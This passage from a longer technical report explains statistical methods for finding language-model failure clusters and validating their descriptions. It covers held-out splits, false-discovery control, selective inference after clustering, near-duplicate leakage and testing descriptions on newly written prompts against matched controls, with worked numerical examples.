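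Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, show how many plausible descriptions a held-out test can remove. They compared an original model with a modified version. For each group of prompts, a language model read about 20 pairs of answers and described how the two models differed. Another language model read held-out prompts from the same group, each with an answer from one of the two models, and scored how well the answer fitted the description of one model or the other, without knowing which had written it.

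The describing model produced 135 descriptions each time it ran on 135 groups of prompts about personality and values. An average of 108 passed for a model that had learned from another model's written reasoning, an average of 41 for a model with ten edited facts, and none for a model trained to forget Harry Potter.

A description can pass the held-out test without being right, though. In a separate experiment, Pope and colleagues instructed one copy of a model to adopt a known persona. Nearly all the descriptions passed, but only about 65% of the groups yielded one that matched the persona. The other groups mostly yielded descriptions of related but vaguer traits, which were still enough to tell the two copies apart.

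Splitting the data also makes small clusters harder to find, and the held-out half can test a description only once. If the analyst sees the 20% and narrows the description in response, the held-out half has become discovery data, and the next estimate needs new prompts.

### Deciding which held-out prompts belong

The clustering program was not run on the held-out prompts, so the analyst needs a rule for assigning them to clusters. One rule assigns a prompt to the time-zone cluster if it lies within a set radius of the cluster's centre. The other uses the cluster's description, and a person or language model decides whether each prompt fits it. Zeng and colleagues use the second rule to check the weaknesses they identified against a separate test set.

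The two rules can give different rates. Suppose 100 held-out prompts fit the description and 20 of them are failures, a rate of 20%. If the radius also takes in 50 prompts about calendar dates, with five failures, the distance rule gives 25/150, or 17%. Both rates are correct, but the 20% is for the phrase that the developer will read and the 17% is for the region that the program found. The analyst should settle on a rule, including the radius or the wording of the instructions, before opening the held-out half.

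An analyst can't use distance to assign successes to clusters if the embedding depends on the outcome. Huang and colleagues embed each question with a description of the error, which a correct answer doesn't have, so placing successes requires an embedding of the prompt alone. Similarly, assigning a new task to a *FailureScope* cluster by which models failed on it would guarantee high failure rates for those models. *FailureScope* reduces this circularity in its leave-one-out test, which predicts a model's failures from clusters formed without that model. But four of the models also determined which tasks counted as hard, so if one of those four is left out, the analyst has to repeat that filter without it.

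### Controlling false discoveries

Using a held-out half of the data removes the bias from discovery, but when the analyst tests many categories on it, some will still look bad by chance. If 50 categories all had the same true failure rate, testing each at the usual 5% level would flag about two.

One response is to limit the chance of even a single false flag, known as the family-wise error rate. The Bonferroni correction does this by dividing the 5% level by the number of tests. A looser standard, the false discovery rate, is the expected share of false flags among all flags. Benjamini and Hochberg published the standard method for controlling it in 1995. The analyst calculates each group's p-value, which is the probability of seeing at least as many failures if the group were ordinary, and sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest. To hold the rate at $q$, the analyst finds the largest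 $i$ for which

$$p_{(i)}\le \frac{i\,q}{m}$$

and flags the groups with the $i$ smallest p-values.

Suppose the eight worst of 50 held-out groups of 20 prompts have 9, 8, 7, 6, 6, 5, 5 and 5 failures. Against a normal failure rate of 10%, their p-values are 0.00006, 0.0004, 0.0024, 0.011 (twice) and 0.043 (three times). Without a correction, all eight are significant at the 5% level. Benjamini–Hochberg flags three, because the third p-value, 0.0024, is below its threshold of 3 × 0.05/50 = 0.003, while the fifth, 0.011, is above its threshold of 0.005. Bonferroni uses a threshold of 0.001 for every group and flags two.

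The Bonferroni correction can miss real weaknesses. A group of 20 needs eight failures to pass, and a group with a true failure rate of 30% has that many only 23% of the time. An analyst can run fewer tests by using the discovery half to choose, say, ten candidates, which relaxes the Bonferroni threshold on the held-out half to p = 0.005. *SubROC* (2025), a method for finding groups on which a classifier does unusually well or badly, splits the data for this reason. It compares each candidate with 1,000 random groups of the same size and class balance, then applies the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which is stricter than Benjamini–Hochberg but remains valid however the groups overlap. Categories of failures often overlap, since a prompt can be about both time zones and calendar dates.

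Slice Finder, the tool that Chung and colleagues built, brought this kind of control to the search for a model's weak spots. It examines groups defined by features, such as "education = doctorate", and compares each group $S$ with all the other examples, $S'$. A group has to pass a significance test (Welch's t-test) and also reach a minimum effect size,

$$\phi=\sqrt2\,\frac{\psi(S)-\psi(S')}{\sqrt{\sigma_S^2+\sigma_{S'}^2}},$$

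where $\psi$ is the average loss, a measure of how wrong the predictions are, and $\sigma^2$ is its variance. The second condition matters because in a large data set even a trivial difference can be significant.

The number of groups Slice Finder will test isn't known in advance, so it uses alpha-investing, which starts with a budget for false flags and adds to it whenever a test gives a significant result. Slice Finder uses the whole available budget on each test instead of saving some for later ones. It first tests groups with few defining features and many members, because Chung and colleagues expect the real problems there.

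This protection has a gap, because Slice Finder discards groups with small effects before testing, and only the groups it tests draw on the budget. Suppose, in the example of 50 equal groups, that the tool kept only those with five or more failures. About two would remain, each with a p-value of 0.043 or less, and both could pass at 5% although neither is worse than the rest. The budget would account for only two tests, even though the tool had looked at 50 groups. Luck is a much smaller problem with thousands of examples per group, but clusters of language model failures are rarely that large.

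Later tools differ in the guarantees they offer against false flags. *AutoSlicer* (2022) searches larger collections of groups with a p-value threshold and a minimum group size. *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (2023) had GPT-3 propose 60 descriptions of how two collections of text differ and kept those with a p-value below 0.001. If none were true, that threshold would let through 0.06 descriptions on average, but the filter used the same part of the data that GPT-3's examples came from. Zeng and colleagues test every group they visit in their tree and acknowledge that they do not correct for the number of tests. They suggest a stricter performance threshold instead, which reduces false flags if ordinary groups are well above it but does not hold the rate of false flags at a set level.

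Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, give the most complete treatment. They audited COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, on 58 groups defined by race, gender and age. Their method flagged groups whose false-positive rate was more than five points above average, while keeping the expected share of false flags to 10%. They also resample the data and record the largest error over all the groups each time. This gives bounds that hold for every group at once, so an analyst can report the worst group without invalidating its bound. Both methods need data that played no part in training the model, and the bounds are loose for small groups. In their main example, the method treats groups below 1% of the data more cautiously, which would mean groups of fewer than 50 prompts if the held-out half contained 5,000.

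A correction for multiple testing is reliable only if the p-values are accurate. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) simulated audits of 26 groups in which no group exceeded the tolerated disparity, so every flag was false. Two approximate tests included for comparison produced far too many flags even with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) points out that effects that survive a correction still tend to be overestimated. It recommends using new data or shrinkage, which pulls each estimate towards the average. In groups of 20 with a failure rate of 10%, chance alone gives the observed rates a standard deviation of 6.7 percentage points. If the observed standard deviation were 9 points, chance would account for 45 of the 81 units of variance and real differences for the other 36. Shrinkage would then keep 36/81, or 44%, of each group's distance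 from the 10% average, so a group with an observed rate of 25% would get an estimate of about 17%.

### Testing whether two clusters differ

Analysts sometimes want to know whether two clusters are really separate, for example before telling a developer that "ignores daylight-saving time" and "gives the wrong date" are two problems. The natural test, comparing the clusters' average positions in the embedding, fails badly because the clustering program assigned the points to clusters by their positions.

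Suppose 100 points follow a single bell curve with standard deviation 1, and a clustering program cuts them at the middle. The upper half averages about 0.8 and the lower half about −0.8, each with a standard deviation of about 0.6. An ordinary t-test then gives a t-value of about 13 and a p-value of practically zero, even though there is only one group. The t-test assumes that the two groups were fixed before anyone saw the points, and any cut through the middle would produce a similar result. *Post-clustering difference testing* (2022) uses the same kind of example to explain "double dipping", the use of one data set both to form a hypothesis and to test it.

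Holding out half the data does not make it valid to test whether clusters differ in the features used to form them. In *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) clustered half of a data set with no real groups, then labelled each remaining point by its three nearest neighbours in the first half. The ordinary test on the remaining points still found differences far too often, because the points' positions had determined which clusters they were assigned to. The same split is valid for comparing failure rates, because the rule that assigns a prompt to a cluster doesn't use the outcome of the answer.

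Gao and colleagues instead change the comparison. Their p-value is the answer to the question: among data sets that would have produced these two clusters, how many show a difference at least this large? To calculate it, they imagine moving the two clusters together or apart along the line between their centres, and find the set $\mathcal S$ of distances at which the algorithm would still return the same clusters. If $d$ is the observed distance and $D$ is the distance that chance would produce, the p-value is

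$$\frac{P(D\ge d,\ D\in\mathcal S)}{P(D\in\mathcal S)}.$$

Suppose the algorithm returns the clusters only when the distance $D$ between their centres is at least 2.8. In two dimensions, with chance variation of scale 1, the probability that $D$ exceeds $t$ is $e^{-t^2/2}$. An observed distance of 2.9 then has an ordinary p-value of 0.015, which looks significant. Correcting for the 2.8 cutoff raises the p-value to $e^{-4.205}/e^{-3.92}\approx 0.75$, because about three quarters of the chance distances that pass the cutoff are at least 2.9.

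Gao and colleagues applied both tests to 600 blood cells of a single type, which clustering had divided into three groups. The ordinary p-value for every pair of groups was below 10⁻³⁰⁷, while the corrected p-values were 0.20, 0.27 and 0.70. When the data contained three real cell types, the corrected p-values were all below 10⁻²⁷. The corrected test can miss real differences. In measurements of penguins, it found no significant difference between three pairs of clusters that contained different species and looked well separated. This happened because the observed distances between the clusters were close to the smallest that would have produced them.

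The method assumes that points scatter around their averages in a bell-shaped pattern with a known spread, which an analyst has to estimate. Gao and colleagues give exact calculations for several kinds of hierarchical clustering, which builds groups by merging the closest pairs. Chen and Witten published a version for k-means in 2023, and *Hierarchical Clustering With Confidence* (2025) adds randomness to the merging so that the test works with any rule for measuring the distance between groups. An analyst who uses UMAP and HDBSCAN could approximate the test by rerunning both on many shifted copies of the data, but text embeddings may not satisfy the assumptions. Even a valid result would show only that the clusters have different average positions, and a developer usually cares more about whether they need different repairs.

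### What the two halves share

A random split puts near-copies of the same prompt on both sides. In the invented log, suppose 30 of the 40 failures in the counting cluster come from one prompt that a scheduled script sent repeatedly. The category's failure rate is 40/160, or 25%, and each half will have about the same rate, which looks like strong confirmation. After the analyst removes the 29 extra copies, 11 failures remain among 131 prompts, or 8.4%, which is below the log's average.

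Near-copies cause the same problem as exact copies. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) analysed 2,316 records of twelve models' attempts at reasoning problems, but the problems were all versions of eight structures, with different numbers and in eleven languages. If an analyst split the records at random, all eight structures would almost certainly appear in both halves, and the held-out rates would show only whether the models fail again on the same eight structures.

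The remedy is to split the data by the unit that repeats. Pope and colleagues put all the answers to one prompt on the same side of the split. In the counting example, the analyst would keep every copy from the script together, and in the reasoning example, all problems with the same structure. Confidence intervals should also be computed by resampling that unit. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026), a study of models that must answer in a fixed format, resamples whole questions with all their attempts, because repeated attempts at one question are not independent.

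The same judge also labels both halves of the data. If it wrongly marks correct times in Phoenix as failures, it will do so in the held-out half too, and the false cluster will keep its high failure rate.

The mix of users is the same too. Suppose the assistant fails on 60% of time-zone conversions that change the date and on 10% of the others, and 30% of the time-zone prompts in the log change the date. The category's failure rate is 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 10% = 25%. If an airline starts using the assistant and the share of date-changing prompts rises to 70%, the rate becomes 45%, although the assistant has not changed. Splitting the log by date, finding the cluster in March's data and measuring it in April's, would catch this shift only if the airline had started using the assistant by April.

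## Whether a description predicts failure on new inputs

A failure pattern that appears in both halves of a log may not hold for new prompts, because both halves come from the same users and the same judge usually grades them. A developer who is about to spend a month fixing time zone errors needs to know whether the assistant will fail on new prompts too. To test this, someone who has read only the cluster's description, such as "converting times between time zones", can write as many new prompts as the analyst needs. The description predicts failure if the assistant gets these prompts wrong more often than comparable prompts that do not fit the description.

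### Preparing the prompts

Before anyone writes a prompt from the description, the analyst fixes its exact wording, the number of prompts and the standard for a failure. An analyst who can still change these after seeing the results can usually find a version that makes the description look predictive. Some descriptions need rewriting before their wording is fixed because they name an error instead of a kind of input. Nobody can write prompts to fit "ignores daylight-saving time", for example, because the fit depends on the model's answer. It could be rewritten as "conversions on dates when only one of the two places observes daylight-saving time". ProbeAgent's triggers already describe inputs.

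Someone who has not seen the failures then writes the prompts. A writer who has read the 50 time-zone failures will tend to reuse their cities, dates and phrasing, so the test will show only that the assistant fails again on nearly the same prompts. A language model can write the prompts if it is given the description and none of the failures. It should be asked for ordinary prompts that a user might send. If it is asked for prompts that the assistant will get wrong, the failure rate will depend on how good the model is at causing failures.

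The new prompts can still include near-copies of logged ones, so the analyst compares the two sets and removes any new prompt that is too close to a logged one. *FailureScope* generated new tasks for its clusters and reports no contamination at a Jaccard overlap of 0.92 or more. If that overlap is between sets of words, the threshold is a weak filter. Two prompts that each contain 20 distinct words and differ only in two city names share 18 of 22 words, an overlap of 0.82, so they would count as different tasks. Replacing names and numbers with placeholders before the comparison would catch such pairs.

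New prompts can also be near-copies of one another. Suppose a writer produces 200 time-zone prompts from 20 templates, using each one ten times with different cities. If the assistant's results within a template have a correlation of 0.2 with one another, the 200 prompts give about as much information as 200/(1 + 9 × 0.2) ≈ 71 unrelated ones. Several writers working separately will usually produce more variety than one.

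The writers also produce matched controls, which are similar in length, format and difficulty but fall outside the category. For time zones, a control could be the question of when a 95-minute meeting in Lisbon ends if it starts at 14:40, which needs arithmetic on clock times but no second time zone. The analyst can match difficulty by the number of steps in the solution or the time a person needs. Matching by the assistant's own failure rate would remove the difference that the test is meant to detect, because the controls would be chosen to fail as often as the category.

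When a description has two parts, it helps to write two sets of controls. "Counting items in long lists" could describe a weakness in counting or a weakness with long lists. One set could ask which item in an equally long list comes last alphabetically, and the other could ask for the number of items in a short list. If the assistant fails on 30% of the prompts in the category and 28% of the alphabet prompts, it probably struggles with long lists, and a developer who relied on the description would try to fix the wrong problem.

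Before the assistant receives any prompt, a second person works out the correct answers and removes prompts that are ambiguous or have no answer.

### Two hundred prompts a side

In the invented example, the analyst tests each of the two clusters with 200 new prompts and 200 controls. Suppose the 40 counting failures in the log came from many different users, not from one repeated script. People check every answer, using a time-zone database and a program that counts list items.

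| Category | Failures on new prompts | Failures on controls | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time zones | 15 of 200 (7.5%) | 12 of 200 (6%) | 1.5 points | −3.4 to 6.4 points |
| Counting in long lists | 60 of 200 (30%) | 12 of 200 (6%) | 24 points | 17 to 31 points |

The interval for a difference between two failure rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, with $n$ prompts on each side, is

$$p_1-p_2\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

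The counting description predicts failure. Even the lower end of its interval is a 17-point gap, so the developer can start work on counting with some confidence.

The time-zone interval includes zero, so the test gives no evidence that the assistant is worse at time zones than at comparable prompts. The two rates may still differ, since a gap of up to 6.4 points would fit the data. But the test rules out a gap as large as the 15 points in the flagged log (25% against 10%), so a developer who cares only about large weaknesses can drop time zones.

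This result depends on checking the answers properly. The original judge wrongly flags 20% of correct time-zone answers and 5% of other correct answers. If the analyst had used this judge, it would have flagged about 50 of the 200 new time-zone prompts and 20 of the controls. The difference would have been 15 points, with an interval from about 8 to 22, so the false cluster would have passed the test on new inputs.

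Human verdicts can also mislead if people apply a different standard from the developer's. Zeng and colleagues used EvalTree on votes from Chatbot Arena and found a group of prompts about communication in sensitive contexts on which GPT-4 ranked well below much weaker models such as Alpaca 13B. Many of these prompts were toxic requests, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused. If people voted on new prompts of the same kind, GPT-4 would presumably rank low again, so the description would predict low scores, but GPT-4's developer would not want to fix the refusals that caused them.

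Removing prompts after seeing the answers can also reverse a result. Suppose the analyst rereads the 12 failed time-zone controls and drops eight as badly worded, but never rereads the failed time-zone prompts. The control failure rate falls to 4 in 192, or 2.1%, and the interval for the difference becomes 1.2 to 9.6 points, which excludes zero.

### How many prompts the test needs

The analyst can work out the number of prompts in advance from the smallest gap worth finding. The usual target is 80% power, which means that a gap of that size would give a significant result in 80% of such tests. At the 5% significance level, the number needed on each side is about

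$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of prompts needed, because the gap is squared in the denominator. The table gives the numbers for controls that fail 6% of the time.

| True failure rate in the category | Prompts needed on each side |
|---|---|
| 30% | about 37 |
| 20% | about 87 |
| 15% | about 180 |
| 10% | about 720 |
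| 7.5% | about 4,400 |

Distinguishing a 20% failure rate from 6% takes 174 answers, which a person could check in about nine hours at three minutes each. Distinguishing 10% from 6% would take 72 hours of checking. Few teams will do that much by hand for every cluster, so the test suits large weaknesses unless a program can check the answers. With 200 prompts a side, the test has 80% power only if the true failure rate in the category is at least about 14%.

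An analyst who tests all 20 clusters also needs to correct for the number of tests. With the Bonferroni correction, distinguishing a 20% failure rate from a 6% rate takes about 165 prompts per group instead of 87. The analyst needs fewer new prompts if they first use the held-out half of the log to discard clusters whose failure rates look ordinary, then write prompts only for the rest.

### How often people's descriptions turn out to be right

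Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people draw correct conclusions from looking at clusters of errors. They trained an image model to detect objects in everyday photographs, then ran two slice discovery algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, which look for groups of similar images on which a model often fails. As a baseline, they grouped misclassified images drawn at random. Each of the three methods supplied four groups for each of five objects (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli), 60 in all.

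Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 groups without knowing which source had produced each group. For each one, they saw up to 20 images, wrote a description of where the model does badly, marked the images that fitted it and rated how hard the description was to write. The students wrote 180 descriptions, three for each group. All three students who saw one of the groups described it as "broccoli on pizza".

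To check a description, Johnson and colleagues used a program to rank images of the object by their similarity to the description, then labelled up to 40 that matched. They excluded 44 descriptions with fewer than 15 matching images, leaving 136. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on the matching images was more than 20 points below its accuracy on the object in general.

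Of the 136 descriptions, 70 (51%) were correct. The share was 35% for the random groups, 49% for PlaneSpot and 73% for Domino, and only Domino was significantly better than the random groups. Students who saw a few unrelated errors and guessed a pattern were therefore right about a third of the time, and PlaneSpot's groups may not have helped them do much better.

Coherence did not help to predict which descriptions were correct. For the groups from the two algorithms, the number of images that a student marked as fitting the description had a correlation of 0.08 with the size of the accuracy gap and 0.06 with whether the description was correct, neither significantly different from zero. When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted, 60% of the descriptions were correct, compared with 61% for all descriptions of these groups. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this happens because the algorithms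 look for groups with many errors, so they can collect the images that the model got wrong from a kind it usually gets right.

The students also disagreed with one another. All three viewers wrote equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the algorithms' groups, and for 30% they wrote three different ones. This disagreement alone makes one person's description of a cluster an unreliable basis for a repair.

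Some features of the study could make these figures too low. With 15 images and an accuracy near 50%, chance gives the measured accuracy a standard deviation of about 13 points, so the 20-point threshold will have misclassified some descriptions. This noise also pulls the two correlations towards zero. A description with a true gap of 15 points counts as wrong, although a developer might well want to know about that gap.

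These figures could also be too high because Johnson and colleagues drew the matching images from the same set that the algorithms had searched. They call these images a new sample, but some of the errors that produced a group could reappear in its test. They measured whether the model does badly on everything in the data that fits the phrase, which is a milder test than checking it on new inputs.

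It isn't clear how far the 51% applies to language models. Models now write most descriptions of language model failures, and ProbeLLM gives its describing model nearby correct answers as well as failures. Several of Johnson and colleagues' students said they would have liked to see more examples than the 20 in the group. Repeating the study with a language model could also make it possible to test every description, because a writer can produce prompts that match an unusual phrase, whereas the researchers had to search a fixed set of photographs. The finding about coherence is more likely to apply, because clustering only failures produces the misleading effect that Johnson and colleagues describe, whatever the model does. The intruder test and the ratings that Huang and colleagues report for ProbeLLM measure coherence and plausibility, so high scores on them are weak evidence that a description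 will predict failure.

### Variants of known failures

ProbeLLM writes new questions, and the tested models fail many of them. These failures don't show whether its descriptions predict failure on new inputs, because ProbeLLM writes the questions before it clusters and describes the failures.

The search is also designed to write near-copies of questions, which may differ only in a name or an attribute. It runs more trials on questions whose near-copies have often failed, so a high failure rate among the near-copies shows only that the search found areas where failures are common and kept sampling there.

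Huang and colleagues' convergence theorem states that enough variants of a known failure will include another failure. It depends on an assumption they call local semantic coherence, which is that every known failure has a neighbourhood, lying inside a failure mode, in which each input has at least some minimum probability of failing. They cite earlier work in which errors clustered among similar inputs. But a test of prediction should check whether the neighbours of a failure also fail, and the theorem assumes that they do.

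Under the theorem, a single further failure is enough to confirm a failure mode. This standard would not separate the invented time-zone prompts from their controls, because the probability of at least one failure is 0.96 in forty time-zone prompts and 0.92 in forty controls.

The proof also does not show that the average failure rate is high, which the appendix requires of a failure mode. Showing this would require counting failures among the variants and comparing their failure rate with that of controls.

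### Old inputs and new models

*FailureScope* makes a testable prediction about new models instead of new inputs. It leaves out one of its 18 models, rebuilds the clusters from the other 17, and predicts in which clusters the missing model will fail more than half the tasks. The nearest-model method uses the results of the most similar model, and the k-nearest-neighbours method (k-NN) uses those of the five most similar. Majority vote, the baseline, uses all 17.

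The paper scores the predictions by AUC (area under the ROC curve), which here is the probability that a cluster on which the model fails gets a higher predicted risk than one on which it does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The average AUC over the 17 models for which it could be calculated was 0.88 for the nearest model, 0.84 for k-NN and 0.74 for majority vote.

The majority vote's score of 0.74 probably comes largely from difficulty, because the next model will probably also fail the clusters that most models fail. Similar models add useful information beyond difficulty. The k-NN scores vary widely around their average. The six models with results on all six benchmarks scored between 0.947 and 1.000, while Yi-34B, with results on only three, scored 0.51. If the method found similar models using the results of the model being predicted on these same tasks, the prediction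 was partly based on the results it was meant to predict.

A second experiment in the paper uses a small sample of tasks to rank the clusters by how weak a model is on them, then compares this ranking with the one from all 1,253 tasks. With 50 tasks spread over the clusters, Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.81, compared with 0.34 for 50 random tasks. With 500 tasks the advantage had disappeared, and three other methods did better. A team that wants a quick profile of a new model could save time this way, but the profile would only cover these 1,253 tasks.

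A description that predicts failure on old inputs may not predict it on new ones. The results on MBPP, a set of Python exercises, are suspicious because GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet failed about 95% of the tasks in a cluster that FailureScope labels as Python function implementation. If a faulty checking program caused most of these failures, it would also fail the next model on the same tasks, and the description would seem to predict failure very well. That model could still pass nearly every new Python exercise with a working checker.

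*FailureScope* already contains most of the material needed to test whether its cluster descriptions predict failure on new inputs. GPT-5.4 wrote 2,424 candidate tasks for the clusters, and 1,203 of them (49.6%) passed validation. Of these, 1,098 target 15 clusters at three levels of difficulty, and the other 105 are altered versions of tasks that test whether rewording or reordering causes a failure. *FailureScope* presents the new tasks as evidence that the failure structure is actionable. It reports how many there are and their difficulty levels but no failure rates, per cluster or overall, so they are not evidence that the descriptions predict failure.

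With about 73 tasks per cluster, failure rates would be informative, because distinguishing a 50% failure rate from a 20% one takes only about 36 tasks per group. Running the frontier models on the released tasks and on matched controls for each cluster would show which of the 15 descriptions predict failure.

### Writing inputs from a description

*Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (Tong, Jones and Steinhardt, 2023) measured failure on inputs written from descriptions. The paper's system, MultiMon, looks for weaknesses in CLIP, a model that turns text and images into embeddings. Many image generators use CLIP to encode prompts. If CLIP gives nearly the same embedding to two sentences with different meanings, such as "a table with a few cups" and "a table with many cups", a generator that relies on it will probably draw the wrong picture for at least one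 of them.

MultiMon collects 150 such pairs from a large set of sentences, and a language model describes the patterns in them. GPT-4 then writes 82 new pairs from each description, and a pair counts as a success if CLIP's embeddings of the two sentences are nearly identical. MultiMon produced 14 descriptions, including "negation" and "quantifiers". Twelve had a success rate of at least 50%, and seven of those reached at least 75%.

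These rates need a baseline, because GPT-4 was told to write pairs that a model with the described weakness might confuse. Tong and colleagues ran the same steps on sentence pairs drawn at random. The describing model still produced plausible descriptions, and GPT-4 still wrote new pairs from them. Two of them judged images for 100 pairs from MultiMon and 100 from the baseline without knowing which was which. At least one image was wrong for 80% of MultiMon's pairs and about 20% of the baseline's. The gap of about 60 points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 49 to 71.

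This is strong evidence that descriptions based on real failures predicted new ones, and the baseline works much like a set of matched controls. But the test compares the two sets of descriptions as a whole, so it does not confirm each of the 14, and it concerns image generators. Tong and colleagues also tested whether language models could name the weaknesses without the collected pairs. The models named only two of the 14, and new pairs written from the models' descriptions succeeded only 29.3% of the time on average.

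The wording of the descriptions affected the results. For weaknesses that all three language models had described, the success rate was 83.3% with Claude's descriptions, 80.2% with GPT-4's and 69.5% with GPT-3.5's. Using GPT-3.5 to write the new pairs also lowered the rates. A low failure rate on new inputs can therefore mean that the weakness is small, that the description is poor or that the model writing the inputs did not follow it.

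Zeng and colleagues first checked EvalTree's weaknesses on a held-out part of the same benchmark, then tested them on inputs from other existing collections rather than generated ones. They found weak and strong groups of questions in MATH, a collection of competition problems, and used embeddings to place questions from a separate benchmark, CollegeMath, in those groups. They did the same with two further collections of conversations. Accuracy was generally below the chosen threshold on questions placed in weak groups and above it on those placed in strong groups. The strong groups act as controls, because a harder benchmark would lower accuracy in every group. The result pools all the weak groups, so any one description could still be wrong.

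In another experiment, Zeng and colleagues had a language model write questions from EvalTree's descriptions, but they used the questions as training data and did not report how often the original model failed on them. On MATH, training on these questions raised accuracy 2.5 times as much as training on questions written from a generic description of the benchmark. It also beat training on questions written from two other methods' lists of weaknesses. This indirectly supports the descriptions, because training on real weaknesses should help more than training on imaginary ones. But the writing model also saw five benchmark questions each time, and specific instructions may produce more varied training questions whether or not they name real weaknesses.

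### Prompts that are harder or odder than real ones

A model can fail on a generated input for reasons unrelated to the description. *AutoDetect* (2024), a framework in which language models write test problems to find another model's weaknesses, reports that a small number of its problems are illogical, such as mathematics problems with no solution. It also reports that repeated runs keep finding weaknesses at a high rate but that the problems they find vary, so a steady failure rate does not mean that each run finds the same weakness.

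A few faulty prompts can produce a false result. Suppose the assistant's true failure rate is 6% both inside and outside a category, but 10% of the prompts in the category have no correct answer and every reply to them counts as a failure. The measured rate in the category is then 10% + 0.9 × 6% = 15.4%. With 200 prompts in each group, the interval for the difference runs from about 3 to 15 percentage points. Category prompts are more likely than controls to have this fault if the writer also finds the subject difficult.

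The failure rate on generated questions also depends on the method used to generate them, not only on the tested model. Huang and colleagues compared ProbeLLM with their own version of AutoDetect, in which the writing model added constraints or required more complex reasoning in each round. Both methods used the same tested model, Llama 3.1 8B, and the same question-writing model. Llama failed on 46% of the questions that AutoDetect generated from MBPP and 90% of those that ProbeLLM generated. On HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday reasoning, it failed on 45% and 75%, respectively.

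A comparison with real prompts can show whether the new ones are unrealistic. The analyst can mix 50 new time-zone prompts with 50 from the log and ask someone to pick out the new ones. If the person can do this because many of the new prompts ask about islands with unusual offsets, while real users mostly ask about London and New York, the writers should revise the new prompts.

Some differences between new prompts and logged ones are easier to correct, by weighting. In the invented counting test, suppose half of the 200 new prompts have lists of 100 items or more. The assistant fails on 45 of these 100 prompts and on 15 of the 100 with shorter lists, or 30% overall. If only 20% of the counting prompts in the log have lists that long, users would see a failure rate of 0.2 × 45% + 0.8 × 15% = 21%. The failure rates for both halves are well above the controls' 6%, so the weakness is real,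 but a developer comparing it with other weaknesses should use the 21% rate.

### Descriptions that are too broad or too narrow

A broad description can fail a test on new inputs even when the model is weak on part of what it covers. Suppose 20 of the invented time-zone prompts require a conversion across the International Date Line, and 12 of the 15 failures are among them. The assistant fails on 60% of those prompts and on 3 of the other 180, or 1.7%. These results don't justify work on time zones in general, but date-line conversions may deserve attention.

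The analyst found the 60% by rereading the results, so it has the same bias as any rate chosen after seeing the data. The analyst also needs to fix the wording of the narrower phrase and then test it on new prompts. If the rate is really that high, even 20 prompts in each group would probably be enough to show a difference between 60% and 6%.

Descriptions that are too narrow pass the test easily. The assistant might fail on 35% of new prompts that fit "counting the names in alphabetical lists of 110 to 120 guests", but a repair that covered only such lists would leave most counting failures in place. To detect this, the analyst writes prompts just outside the description, such as lists of 80 guests or 115 tools. If the assistant fails on these nearly as often, the description should be broader. Controls on a completely different subject would not reveal the problem, because the assistant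 does well on them whether or not the description is too narrow.

People may also apply the phrase to a different range of inputs than the clustering program did. Given "long lists", one writer could produce lists of 15 items and another lists of 500. The analyst should record the length of each list and keep the short ones even if the assistant counted them correctly. If the lengths vary widely, the phrase is too vague to give a clear test result, and adding a number to it before the freeze will help.

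### After a model update

A category that predicts failure in one version of a model may not do so in the next. When Huang and colleagues ran ProbeLLM on four OpenAI models, the average error rate fell from 75% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 29% for GPT-5.2, and the number of clusters fell from 16 to 5. GPT-5.2 had ten clusters, however, in the runs that used other models to write the questions. Huang and colleagues conclude that whole categories of weakness are disappearing in newer models, but ProbeLLM wrote different questions for each model, so the results don't show whether any particular weakness of GPT-3.5 Turbo remained in GPT-5.2.

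Running the same frozen prompts on both versions answers that more directly. In the invented example, the new version might fail on 24 of the 200 counting prompts instead of 60, and on 10 of the 200 controls instead of 12. The failure rate falls by 18 points for counting and by one point for the controls, so nearly all the improvement is specific to counting. At 12%, the counting failure rate is still more than twice that of the controls.

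Some weaknesses persist in later systems. Tong and colleagues took 27 prompts from the figures of their first version, published in June 2023, and tried them on DALL-E 3, an image generator released afterwards. About 69% still produced failures. That is a high rate, but they had chosen those prompts for the figures because they showed failures well, and they ran no control prompts. *FailureScope* tested only models from the same range of ability, and does not claim that clusters built from models of 7 to 70 billion parameters would carry over to much stronger ones without being rebuilt.

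If the developer trains on the test prompts, reusing them makes the repair look more successful than it is. Suppose the repaired assistant fails on only 4% of the old counting prompts, but on 22% of 200 fresh ones that a new writer produces from the same frozen description. The assistant has mostly learned the old prompts. The developer should keep the test prompts out of the training data and have new ones written after each repair. The analyst also has to collect and cluster the new version's failures, because repeating old tests cannot reveal a weakness that the update introduced.
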